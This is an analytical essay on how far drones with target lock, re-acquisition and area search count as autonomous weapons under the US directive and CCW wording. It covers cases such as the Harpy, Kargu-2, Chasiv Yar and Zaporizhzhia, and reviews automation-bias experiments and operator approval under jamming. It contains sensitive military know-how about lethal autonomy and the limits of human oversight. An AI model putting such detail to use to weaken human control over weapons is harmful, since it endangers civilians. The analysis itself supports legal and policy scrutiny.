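Software updates can reduce human control even if the drone never selects a target. CSIS reports that developers have extended the range of target recognition from 300 metres to as much as two kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. A person marks the target in both cases, but the longer flight leaves far more time for a bus to pull up beside it after the link is lost. The software-update objection is strong here, and rules that cover only autonomous target selection would not address it. A limit on how long or how far a drone may follow a target without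 contact would do so more directly.

The ICRC (2026) has a related worry that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they target. Commanders can extend the strong claim in this way without any change to the software, by first using the weapons in empty fields and gradually accepting their use in villages where they believe few people remain.

### Military need and the law

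Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. His prediction may well be right, but a commander cannot use it to determine which attacks are lawful.

Ukraine justifies its military AI by citing its right to self-defence under the UN Charter. That right allows Ukraine to fight, but international humanitarian law governs how both attacker and defender do so. Soldiers keep their duties towards civilians even when the enemy violates that law. The Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* describes the need to build lawful autonomous systems against an enemy that "operates without restrictions" as one of the biggest challenges for regulators.

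Supporters of autonomy can argue that they need no exemption because the rules on proportionality and precaution already take account of military need. A unit that is heavily jammed, has no fibre-optic drones and has lost half its operators has fewer feasible ways to attack than a well-supplied one. This argument is convincing for target lock, because the operator has looked at the target and a drone that reaches it may well be safer for everyone nearby than one that falls short.

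The argument from scarcity works less well for a drone that searches for its target. Scarcity can excuse a unit for not using a better weapon it does not have, but it does not make an unidentified vehicle a lawful target. Under the law of war, and under Geneva Call's guidelines for Ukrainian troops, an attacker who doubts whether something is a military target must hold back until someone has checked. Supporters of the strong claim therefore need to show that the drone or the choice of area can remove that doubt. They may be able to show this for a tank on an empty road, but the shortage of operators does not help their case for a van or a person walking along a tree line.

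## Whether locking on to a target amounts to choosing it

An operator who marks a truck on a screen has chosen that truck, and a drone that then hits it has carried out that choice. But if the truck passes behind a barn and two similar trucks come out on the other side, the drone may follow the wrong one and hit something nobody chose, even though the crew used the same aircraft and software as in any other attack with target lock.

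The American directive and the ICRC's proposed treaty both leave ordinary target lock outside their strictest controls, so the limits of target lock help determine which drones those controls cover. The interpretation that best fits the definitions is that locking on does not amount to choosing as long as the drone will strike only the object a person marked. This is fairly easy to accept for a drone that never loses sight of its target, but harder to apply when the software has to work out whether an object is the same one, or when the drone may strike a different object instead.

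### From following to searching

In ordinary target lock, the drone follows an object the operator has marked, such as a truck. This is the least a drone can do by itself at the end of its flight. If the link fails, the operator's decision still determines which object the drone hits, though the operator can no longer reverse it.

After an operator marks a truck, smoke, trees or a bridge may hide it for a few seconds. Some software can then find it again by matching the current camera image with what the operator marked. The match is unlikely to be wrong when the truck is alone on an open road, but it may be close to a guess in a convoy of identical trucks.

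If a drone cannot find the tank its operator marked, it could also hit another tank nearby. An army might well want this, since the drone is lost either way and one enemy tank may be worth as much as another. But nobody would have looked at the second tank or at what is next to it.

At the far end of the scale, planners give the drone an area and a class of object, such as tanks or radars, and the drone attacks something there that fits. Nobody marks a specific target. The planners still choose the description, but what fits it depends on what is in the area when the drone arrives.

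One drone can do several of these things in a single flight. It might look for the marked truck and substitute another if it cannot find it, and a crew with no link to the drone would have no way of knowing which had happened.

### The American and CCW wording

The Department of Defense directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A loitering munition that picks out a truck and gives its operator ten seconds to cancel is therefore autonomous under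 the directive, even if the operator cancels most attacks.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer to impact. The operator only has to decide which targets to attack. Just Security roughly equates this category with having a human in the loop. However, a drone that has locked on to its target and lost its link is still semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target, even though nobody can now stop the drone.

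The experts at the CCW talks worked with a shorter description. In a United Nations transcript of their 2026 debate, Nigeria's delegate summarised the draft paragraph as covering a system's capacity to "identify, select, and engage targets" without intervention by the person operating it. Nigeria supported the wording, calling it clear and technologically neutral. The wording is clear for a drone that only follows a marked truck, because a person has identified and selected the truck and the drone only engages it.

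The table applies both texts to the scale. The entries for the CCW description are less certain, because it contains much less about what selecting means.

| What the drone does | What a person chose | American category | CCW description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a marked object | That object | Semi-autonomous | Not covered |
| Finds the marked object again after losing sight of it | That object | Semi-autonomous, if the design allows it to strike only that object | Probably not covered, because a person made the selection |
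| Strikes another object of the same class | The first object, or a group that includes both | Autonomous, unless the operator chose the group | Probably covered, but unclear if a person chose the group |
| Searches an area for any object of a class | An area and a description | Autonomous, unless procedures leave only chosen targets for it to find | Covered |

Under the American directive, an autonomous weapon is also operator-supervised if its design lets a person step in and end the attack. The directive may change because the president has ordered a rewrite, and the CCW text may change because the states have yet to draft their instrument.

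### Finding the same truck again

Suppose a marked truck drives into a wood and a truck drives out twenty seconds later. The software compares the two and continues the attack if they look similar enough. This probably doesn't count as selecting a new target, because the operator chose the first truck and the software is searching for it. The directive also lists tracking and identifying possible targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. A strict reader could argue that the drone has made a new selection, since the directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement.

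If the software finds the wrong truck, the directive would class the strike as an "unintended engagement", meaning force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This is a sensible way to treat an occasional error. But if the designers accepted a match so loose that the drone will go ahead with its attack after finding any truck within a few hundred metres of the wood, it would be misleading to treat each wrong truck as a malfunction, because they designed the drone to attack trucks other than the intended one.

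Neither text specifies how close the match must be, and no single threshold would suit every attack. A truck cannot go far in two seconds out of view, but after two minutes on a busy road, the same degree of resemblance is much weaker evidence that the software has found the same truck. The cautious design breaks off the attack when the software cannot tell candidates apart. The attacker loses some drones this way, and an army short of them may prefer a looser setting.

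Human operators also mistake one truck for another, but they have at least looked at the truck they attack and decided to attack it. If a drone makes the same mistake without a link to its operator, it attacks a truck that no one decided to attack, because the operator chose a different one. An investigator will therefore not find a person who chose the target, though this doesn't make the drone's error any more likely or more harmful.

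### Choosing a group of targets

The directive lets an operator choose either a single target or a "specific target group", which it defines as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not count. An operator who selects the five tanks in a certain field has therefore chosen all five, and a drone that hits any of them is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead tells the drone to attack tanks of that model, the drone is autonomous, even if it flies the same route and hits the same tank.

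Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, an attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, comes close to the first case. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their course after losing the radio signal, use their cameras to identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. Parked aircraft suit this method because they are likely to still be where the operator saw them a minute earlier.

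Moving vehicles are a harder case. An article in Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, even inside the area the brigade set. According to the article, doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the choice of the formation.

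That seems right in most circumstances. The drones can recognise a tank, but they probably cannot tell whether it was in the original formation. A defender of the attack could answer that if there are no other tanks for miles, every tank the drones find must have been in that formation. This is a good answer in empty country with recent reconnaissance, but a weaker one if a second unit may have moved in or if the attacker's side is using captured tanks in the area.

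The CCW description, as Nigeria summarised it, has no separate concept of a target group. One could say that a person who chooses a formation has selected the targets, which would leave the drones outside the description, or equally that the drone selects whichever tank it hits. The states drafting the instrument would do well to settle this, since the question is likely to come up often with swarms.

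### What a drone can do and what its users intend

The definitions also differ on whether functions that a crew never uses count. Nigeria's summary refers to a system's capacity, so it seems to cover a drone with a working search function even if its crew only ever used target lock. The directive's main definition is similar, since it covers weapons that "can" select targets. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what someone intends the weapon to do.

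Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. This view has some merit, because an army that deliberately keeps a person in control should get some credit for it. But a test of intention is very hard for an outsider to apply. Investigators may be able to recover a search function from a wreck, but they usually can't learn from it what orders the crew had. A test of capacity would cover some drones that nobody would ever use to search, and it would need to distinguish a function already on board from one that a later update could add.

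### The Harpy and the radar it was sent to find

The Israeli Harpy, a radar-homing drone that has existed since the early 1990s, is the oldest commonly cited example. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. Although how the weapon works is well established, whether it counts as autonomous is a matter of interpretation and may change from one mission to the next.

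The directive makes an exception for "fire and forget" weapons and others that lock on after launch. It treats them as semi-autonomous if their users rely on procedures to make it as likely as possible that the weapon will find only the targets an operator selected. If analysts have watched one air-defence radar for a week and know of no other within the Harpy's search area, a crew that launches a Harpy at it has chosen that radar in a fairly ordinary sense, just as if the crew had entered its coordinates. If the crew sends the Harpy to wait over a long stretch of front and attack whichever radar switches on, the crew has chosen a class of target rather than a particular radar.

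The exception fits loitering munitions less well than it fits missiles. It concerns the targets within the sensor's reach "when the seeker activates", which for a missile may be a few seconds before impact. A Harpy can search for much longer, so the procedures would have to account for every radar that might start transmitting during the search. A unit could probably meet this standard for a short search of a small area, but a claim to have met it over a wide front for several hours would deserve a lot of scepticism.

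The same distinction applies to the Harpy drones that India used in May 2025. The attacks may have been semi-autonomous if Indian planners sent each drone at a radar they had already located, but they were autonomous if the drones waited for any Pakistani radar to transmit. Satellite photographs of the damage would look the same in both cases. The CCW description covers the Harpy either way, because the drone can identify, select and engage a radar by itself.

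### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 a UN panel reported that Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, during the country's second civil war. By Just Security's account, the drone identified supply convoys and retreating fighters and engaged them without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts have concluded that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes from start to finish.

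The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in use in Libya, but the missing data connection is not very strong evidence that the drone selected its own targets. A drone with target lock also attacks without a connection if it loses contact after the operator has marked a target. To show that the Kargu-2 selected its own targets, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had marked the convoys first, perhaps from the operator's equipment or a witness.

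STM's account does not settle the matter either, because a force in the field may use a drone differently from how its manufacturer intended. Even if no operator marked an individual vehicle, an operator may have selected a particular convoy, which could count as a specific target group under the American definition. Retreating fighters spread across a road would be much harder to count as one. The Libyan case shows that a UN panel took the use of such weapons seriously in 2021, but it is weak evidence that a drone had already chosen whom to attack.

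### The Swedish trial and its map

The 2026 trial of the Swedish drone that Amir describes provides firmer evidence of machine selection, in much more controlled conditions. The drone reportedly struck its target successfully, but how far the person who drew its map had chosen that target depends on what the map contained.

If the map only set the boundary of the area, the drone was searching for a target within it and would count as autonomous under both texts. If a person had marked several particular objects on the map and the drone decided which to hit first, it could count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because ranking selected targets is one of the functions the directive allows. A headline that the drone "picked its own target" would be accurate in both cases. A map that marks places the drone must not attack is also useful, but it only narrows the range of possible targets.

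A trial also cannot establish how such a drone would perform in a war. The trial's organisers can control who enters the area and check afterwards whether the drone hit an acceptable target, but a commander in Ukraine would often be unable to do either.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, has given the clearest account of a drone searching for people. In June 2026 he told New Scientist about a trial two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator Mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

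If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the trial clearly meets both the American and the CCW definitions, because nobody marked a target or chose a particular group, and the drones attacked what they found in an area. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, which suggests that the class of targets was very broad. The software must still have had some way of telling a target from a tree or a rock, but nothing in his description indicates that it distinguished soldiers who could fight from those who were wounded or surrendering.

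The evidence that the drones killed anyone is less direct. Since they sent back no pictures, Ukrainian forces flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No recording connects those deaths to the ten drones. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so artillery or an ordinary FPV drone could have killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators.

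Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and a story about a weapon that kills everything it sees may impress buyers as well as alarm the public. But admitting to such a trial is somewhat risky for a company whose government officially keeps people in the decision. His account makes it likely that the trial took place and plausible that people died, but it doesn't establish how many attacks failed, what else the drones hit, or whether they killed the soldiers seen later.

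### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone responsible. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

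Investigators examined wreckage from the drone that killed the three people and from other drones of the same type, the Molniya. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the wreckage, investigators found small Nvidia computers, which are not sold in Russia but are available from resellers (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

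The builders had not encrypted the software. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the object-recognition code was still readable, and Ukrainian officials said it showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to attack. The computer also held terrain images that could keep the drone on course. Investigators in this case therefore had the kind of evidence that was missing in Libya and near Chasiv Yar, but no account from anyone who launched the drones.

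The experts concluded from the wreckage that a Russian operator probably programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that as it approached, its software probably looked for something it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that the drone missed the tanks.

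The deaths are well established, and the absence of an antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. That the drone chose the propane tanks is an inference. Code can show what a drone was able to attack without recording what it did attack. A drone that navigates by images of the ground could also fly to a preset point without choosing a target there. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Ukraine had found similar wrecks before July, which makes it more likely that this drone was built the same way.

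Even if the experts are right on every point, "fully autonomous" may be the wrong description under the American definition. If the petrol station was the target, a person selected it and the software only decided which part to hit. That would be guidance towards a selected target, as when a locked drone steers for a truck's engine. If the propane tanks were the targets, the software selected them. The directive does not specify how large an individual target can be, so the description depends on whether the station counts as one target or several.

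A useful test is what the drone would have done if it had drifted off course and arrived over a neighbouring yard that also had propane tanks. It should have broken off if it was limited to the chosen station, but if it was searching for tanks, it would have attacked the yard. In that second case, the operator chose only where the drone would start looking. The wreckage, as reported, does not establish how the software would have behaved.

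Meduza also reports that Ukraine has been testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, now a former defence minister. No deaths from those tests have come to light. In Zaporizhzhia, if the reconstruction is correct, somebody sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city and had no way to call it back. That decision endangered the people there before the software picked out a tank.

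## Whether an operator's approval means anything under time pressure and jamming

Governments often defend their use of attack drones by pointing out that a person approves each strike. The record of an attack could look the same whether that person studied the target for ten minutes or pressed a button after a glance.

An operator's approval is a judgement only if the operator has enough information to tell what the target is, enough time to think, a real option to refuse, and some understanding of how the system fails. Existing definitions of meaningful human control set similar conditions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that recur in them: trained operators with clear information, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, a predictable and well-tested system, and a framework for accountability. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and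 Xu, 2025) refers to "informed choices within adequate timeframes". "Adequate" is hard to define because the time needed depends on the target and its surroundings. Three seconds may be plenty for a tank alone in a field but far too few for a van outside a clinic.

### Poor video, late orders and unfamiliar failures

Jamming and distance can reduce an operator's video to a few blurred shapes. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested how a poor picture affects decisions to shoot. In 2024, 54 trainee officers in Australia played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon, watching filmed scenes and deciding whether to fire at a person who might be a threat. Another 27 watched darker, blurred versions. Each participant saw twelve clips, some with the kind of labels that image-recognition software adds.

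Participants decided correctly 77.6 per cent of the time with clear video and 69.4 per cent with blurred video. The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. Participants who decided wrongly were overwhelmingly confident, and confidence was higher in the blurred round than in the clear one.

Some results were much worse than these averages. In half the clips, the person held either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When the person wore military clothing and the label on the screen was wrong, the researchers' model estimated a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision on clear video for the rifle, but only 32 per cent for the camera. On blurred video, the chance for the camera fell to about 20 per cent, so trainees would usually have shot someone who was holding a camera. An operator's feeling of certainty is therefore a poor safeguard when the object is unfamiliar and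 the video is poor.

An operator may also have a "reject" button but be discouraged from using it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about civil emergencies, warns that operators may keep formal responsibility but lose "the practical conditions for meaningful interruption, dissent or alternative interpretation". In a military setting, this could happen if the interface required a written reason for every refusal but not for approvals, or if a commander ranked crews by the number of targets they struck.

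Jamming can also prevent an operator from refusing an attack. If contact is lost, a drone that must wait for approval does not attack, but one that attacks unless someone stops it goes ahead as if the operator had consented.

An abort order takes time, even over a working link. Suppose an ambulance appears 11 seconds before impact and buildings will block the signal for the final four. The operator has seven seconds to notice and recognise the ambulance, decide, and act. An operator who takes eight may judge the situation well but too late to affect the strike. If the picture has frozen, the operator may not know whether the order arrived.

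Operators can learn how the system fails partly through training. Deveraux recommends certifying the people who plan and launch autonomous weapons and giving them a formal military qualification. That would help, but crews need specific knowledge, such as how the software performs in snow, at dusk or when a vehicle is partly hidden. An overall accuracy figure is of little use for this, and an update can change the software's mistakes after the crew has learned to expect the old ones.

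### Twenty drones in sixty seconds

Suppose twenty drones each find a possible target at the same moment, and each needs an answer within sixty seconds. A single operator has three seconds per drone, ignoring the time it takes to switch between pictures. If a proper look takes fifteen seconds, one operator can judge four of the twenty, and judging them all takes five operators.

Dividing the minute by twenty makes sense only if the twenty decisions are separate. If all the drones are heading for aircraft parked on one airfield, a minute may be enough for a single judgement about the airfield. But if they have found twenty vehicles in different streets, the operator has to consider who is near each one, and three seconds is hardly long enough to see the picture clearly.

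Research on people who supervise several machines suggests that they reach their limits well before this. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the management of aircraft and other systems, reviews field studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One person in those studies managed to supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Directing a group is also easier than judging a separate strike for each of its members. American civil rules do not let one person fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

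In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) asked operators how many drones they thought they could manage. The average answer was 7.54 with software that advised them what to do next and 6.83 without it. Both figures are far below twenty, though they are beliefs about searching, not measurements of the ability to judge strikes. The software also gave operators extra tasks, which may partly explain why it raised the number so little.

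Armed forces can hire more operators, send fewer drones at once or let software do more of the searching. The last option is the cheapest and lets one person review more targets, but that person then sees mainly what the software selects and may come to accept its suggestions out of habit.

### Automation bias and the experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion more readily than its accuracy warrants. A person may act on bad advice or overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine, and it can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,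 but the crew rejected the identification.

In a 2022 experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify military aircraft with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, but this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

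In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

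In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed it from a correct answer to a wrong one in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages are of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' model predicts that cadets would make this switch 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

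The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That comparison deserves some caution because the researchers counted anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice. The number of trials they report is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the count includes people whose first answer was already right.

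Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. People who understand that some systems deserve more trust than others should give more weight to a well-tested adviser, as the cadets did, which suggests that telling operators about a system's testing is worthwhile.

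The advice in this experiment was wrong about half the time, but an army would field only software that was usually right. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that the paper cites, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. The West Point figures may therefore understate automation bias with good software, because an operator who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

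In *Black Box Warfare*, a much larger study, Israeli researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, particularly if expected civilian harm was high. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. In the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports no evidence of automation bias and stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

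The Israeli study is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to software. It is weaker evidence that they would catch the software's mistakes, since a person can prefer a human source and still fail to notice a bad target from either source. In the study, the added explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but they also made people readier to approve strikes, which is an improvement only if the strikes deserve approval.

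In civilian research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts performed tasks like those in their own jobs, and many of the studies that found it had used online workers with no stake in the result. This is fairly reassuring about trained drone crews. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in medical pathology, is less reassuring because time pressure appeared to make the consequences of automation bias worse, though it did not make the bias more frequent.

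None of these experiments reproduced a drone crew's working conditions. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither could measure how people perform ten hours into a shift. The participants also faced no jamming or enemy attack. The results show that people can resist bad advice from a machine when they are rested and able to check it, but not that they will do so at the front.

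### Rubber stamps in Ukraine and Gaza

Military leaders tend to promise speed and human judgement together. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a statement from March 2026, during the war with Iran, in which Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds. Both claims can be true if the software saves time on searching databases and passing messages, but the added speed undermines human decisions if it comes from cutting the time people used to spend thinking about the target.

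The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts and commanders using Ukraine's Avengers platform may "rubber-stamp" recommendations that they cannot properly re-evaluate. The platform's peak of 12,000 identifications a week works out at one every 50 seconds. A single analyst would quickly fall behind, but if ten were always on duty, each would have more than eight minutes per item. The article gives no figures for staffing or for how often Ukrainians reject a recommendation, so rubber-stamping in Ukraine remains a plausible risk rather than an established practice.

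The evidence that operators rubber-stamped targets in Gaza is disputed. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were prepared to accept. If they are right, the most important judgement was the choice of that threshold, and even an attentive operator could have corrected only some of its effects.

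The Cipher Brief proposes limiting the number of urgent alerts each person receives and showing the software's reasons and confidence with each alert. It would treat approval rates close to 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign and audit how often people overrule the system. These measures are sensible, though approval rates would also be high if the software screened out false targets very well. A force could test whether its operators are exercising judgement by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many they catch.

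Even careful approval of each target does not limit the number of targets. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds fifty in a day. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or attack them all. Shereshevsky worries that faster targeting will remove this restraint without anyone breaking the law. The concern is theoretical, but a rule requiring approval of each strike would not address it.

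### A mistaken order in Afghanistan

A person can have most of what a sound decision requires and still decide wrongly. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes an August 2009 battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into the fighting. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers.

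Ramos agrees that AI might have prevented the mistake by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but argues that it should only inform such decisions. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from behaviour and context, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge," Ramos writes. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to confuse them.

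The story is better evidence for a software check than for human judgement. Ramos had experienced soldiers, several sources of information and full authority to hold fire. But the sources may not have been independent, since everyone on the ridge expected an approaching enemy and may have interpreted ambiguous movement as one. Drone operators face a similar problem when the software's label and their own impression come from the same poor video, because agreement between the two is then much weaker evidence than it seems.

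Ramos's broader argument is strongest for people in a crowded street, where intention matters and appearances mislead. It is weaker for an air-defence radar, which is a lawful target whatever its crew is thinking. The ICRC makes a similar distinction between people and military objects in its proposed treaty, although Ramos's argument comes from experience of combat.

### Control or command

Because approval during a strike is so often rushed or impossible, one response is to have people make their decisions earlier. Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They base this on mission command, in which Western armies tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, but let them decide how. A commander would set a machine's purpose, its constraints and the risk it may take, and the machine would act within them without approval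 for each step.

The term comes from an earlier proposal by the researcher Devitt, who compared such instructions to the advance directives that patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves. The comparison suits jamming because a commander who expects to lose contact can decide beforehand what the drone may do, much as a patient can refuse a treatment in advance.

The proposal does not depend on a continuous link, which an enemy will try to cut, and it does not make every action wait for a human reply. DARPA has tried something similar. According to *GURU*, one mission commander in its CODE programme supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. In those trials, supervision must have consisted largely of instructions the commander had already given.

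But mission command assumes a subordinate who understands the reason for an order. A lieutenant told to clear a road of enemy vehicles will probably stop on finding it full of refugees, even if the order did not mention them. Hepworth and colleagues concede much of this point when they compare command principles with the abilities of machines. They rate machines as capable of accepting risk but incapable of mutual trust, and only partly suited to shared understanding, a commander's intent and disciplined initiative, which are the qualities that make it safe to leave a human subordinate unsupervised.

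Critics also object that command puts the human decision too far from the killing. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describes the intuition that something has gone wrong when a decision to kill involves "nothing more than a target list and an on-off switch". Deveraux answers that people exercise their judgement in planning, but this does not show that anyone considered the particular person or vehicle the weapon hit.

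The four conditions for a real approval are also a fair test of a commander's approval. A commander planning a strike usually has far more time than an operator watching the last seconds of a flight, can refuse by not launching, and can ask specialists how the weapon fails. But the commander lacks current information, which may not matter for a radar on an empty hill but usually does in a town. If a force cannot keep a working link and an unhurried operator for a strike in a town, it should treat that as a reason to use a different weapon or not to attack, because approving the strike earlier does not supply the missing information.

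## How often these weapons hit the wrong target

Even when a person approves every strike, an army can kill people it never meant to attack, because operators misread images and drones go off course. Supporters of autonomy expect software to make fewer of these mistakes than a tired operator, while opponents expect more. Settling this requires knowing how often each attacks the wrong target, but most published figures give the share of drones that hit the object they were flying towards. If an operator mistakes a school bus for an army truck and the drone hits it, the manufacturer can count it as a hit.

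### Four kinds of error

Claims about accuracy often combine four kinds of failure that have different causes. Measuring how often each kind happens requires knowing how many times it could have happened.

| Error | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the intended target | A drone sent at a gun lands in a field | All drones launched, or all that began an attack |
| Striking a protected person or object | An operator marks an ambulance as an army truck | All attacks, or all the protected people and objects that the operator or software saw |
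| Striking one's own side | A searching drone attacks a friendly vehicle | All attacks in areas where friendly troops are present |
| Failing to abort | An attack continues after children walk into view | All attacks that should have stopped |

One strike can belong in more than one row. For example, a drone that misses a gun and hits the farmhouse beside it, perhaps because of jamming, has both missed its target and struck a protected object.

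A drone's hit rate depends on whether aborted flights are counted. DW reported that a Ukrainian crew testing a German AI drone had to abort a flight because the sky had clouded over and the pilot was having trouble navigating. On the next deployment the crew hit a truck, and credited the better weather. The hit rate was 50% per launch but 100% per attack, because the aborted flight counts as a launch but not as an attack. Aborting was probably the right result for anyone living nearby, but neither rate counts it as a success.

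An operator who ignores every reason to stop will tend to have a better hit rate than a careful colleague, because the attacks the colleague calls off never become hits. A drone with no link and no software for recognising bystanders will never abort an attack to spare them, however accurately it flies.

### What sellers' hit rates measure

The Pentagon plans to install Shield AI's Hivemind software on LUCAS drones. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026), company executive Ryan Tseng claims that munitions using Hivemind hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts. On its own, that figure could refer to every munition launched or only to those that got close enough to attack. If an air force launches 100 drones, the enemy shoots down 40 and 45 of the remaining 60 hit, the hit rate is 45 per cent by the first method and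 75 per cent by the second.

The best-known Ukrainian claim is about the TFL-1, a target-lock module that takes over for roughly the last 500 metres of flight. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that hit rates in one brigade rose from 20 to 80 per cent, and describes the data as preliminary. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the module, told UNITED24 Media's Litnarovych in September 2025 that it made strikes two to four times as effective. In another article by Litnarovych, the company claimed two to five times. The width of these ranges suggests that the gain varies a lot between units, and the brigade's fourfold gain is at or near the top of both.

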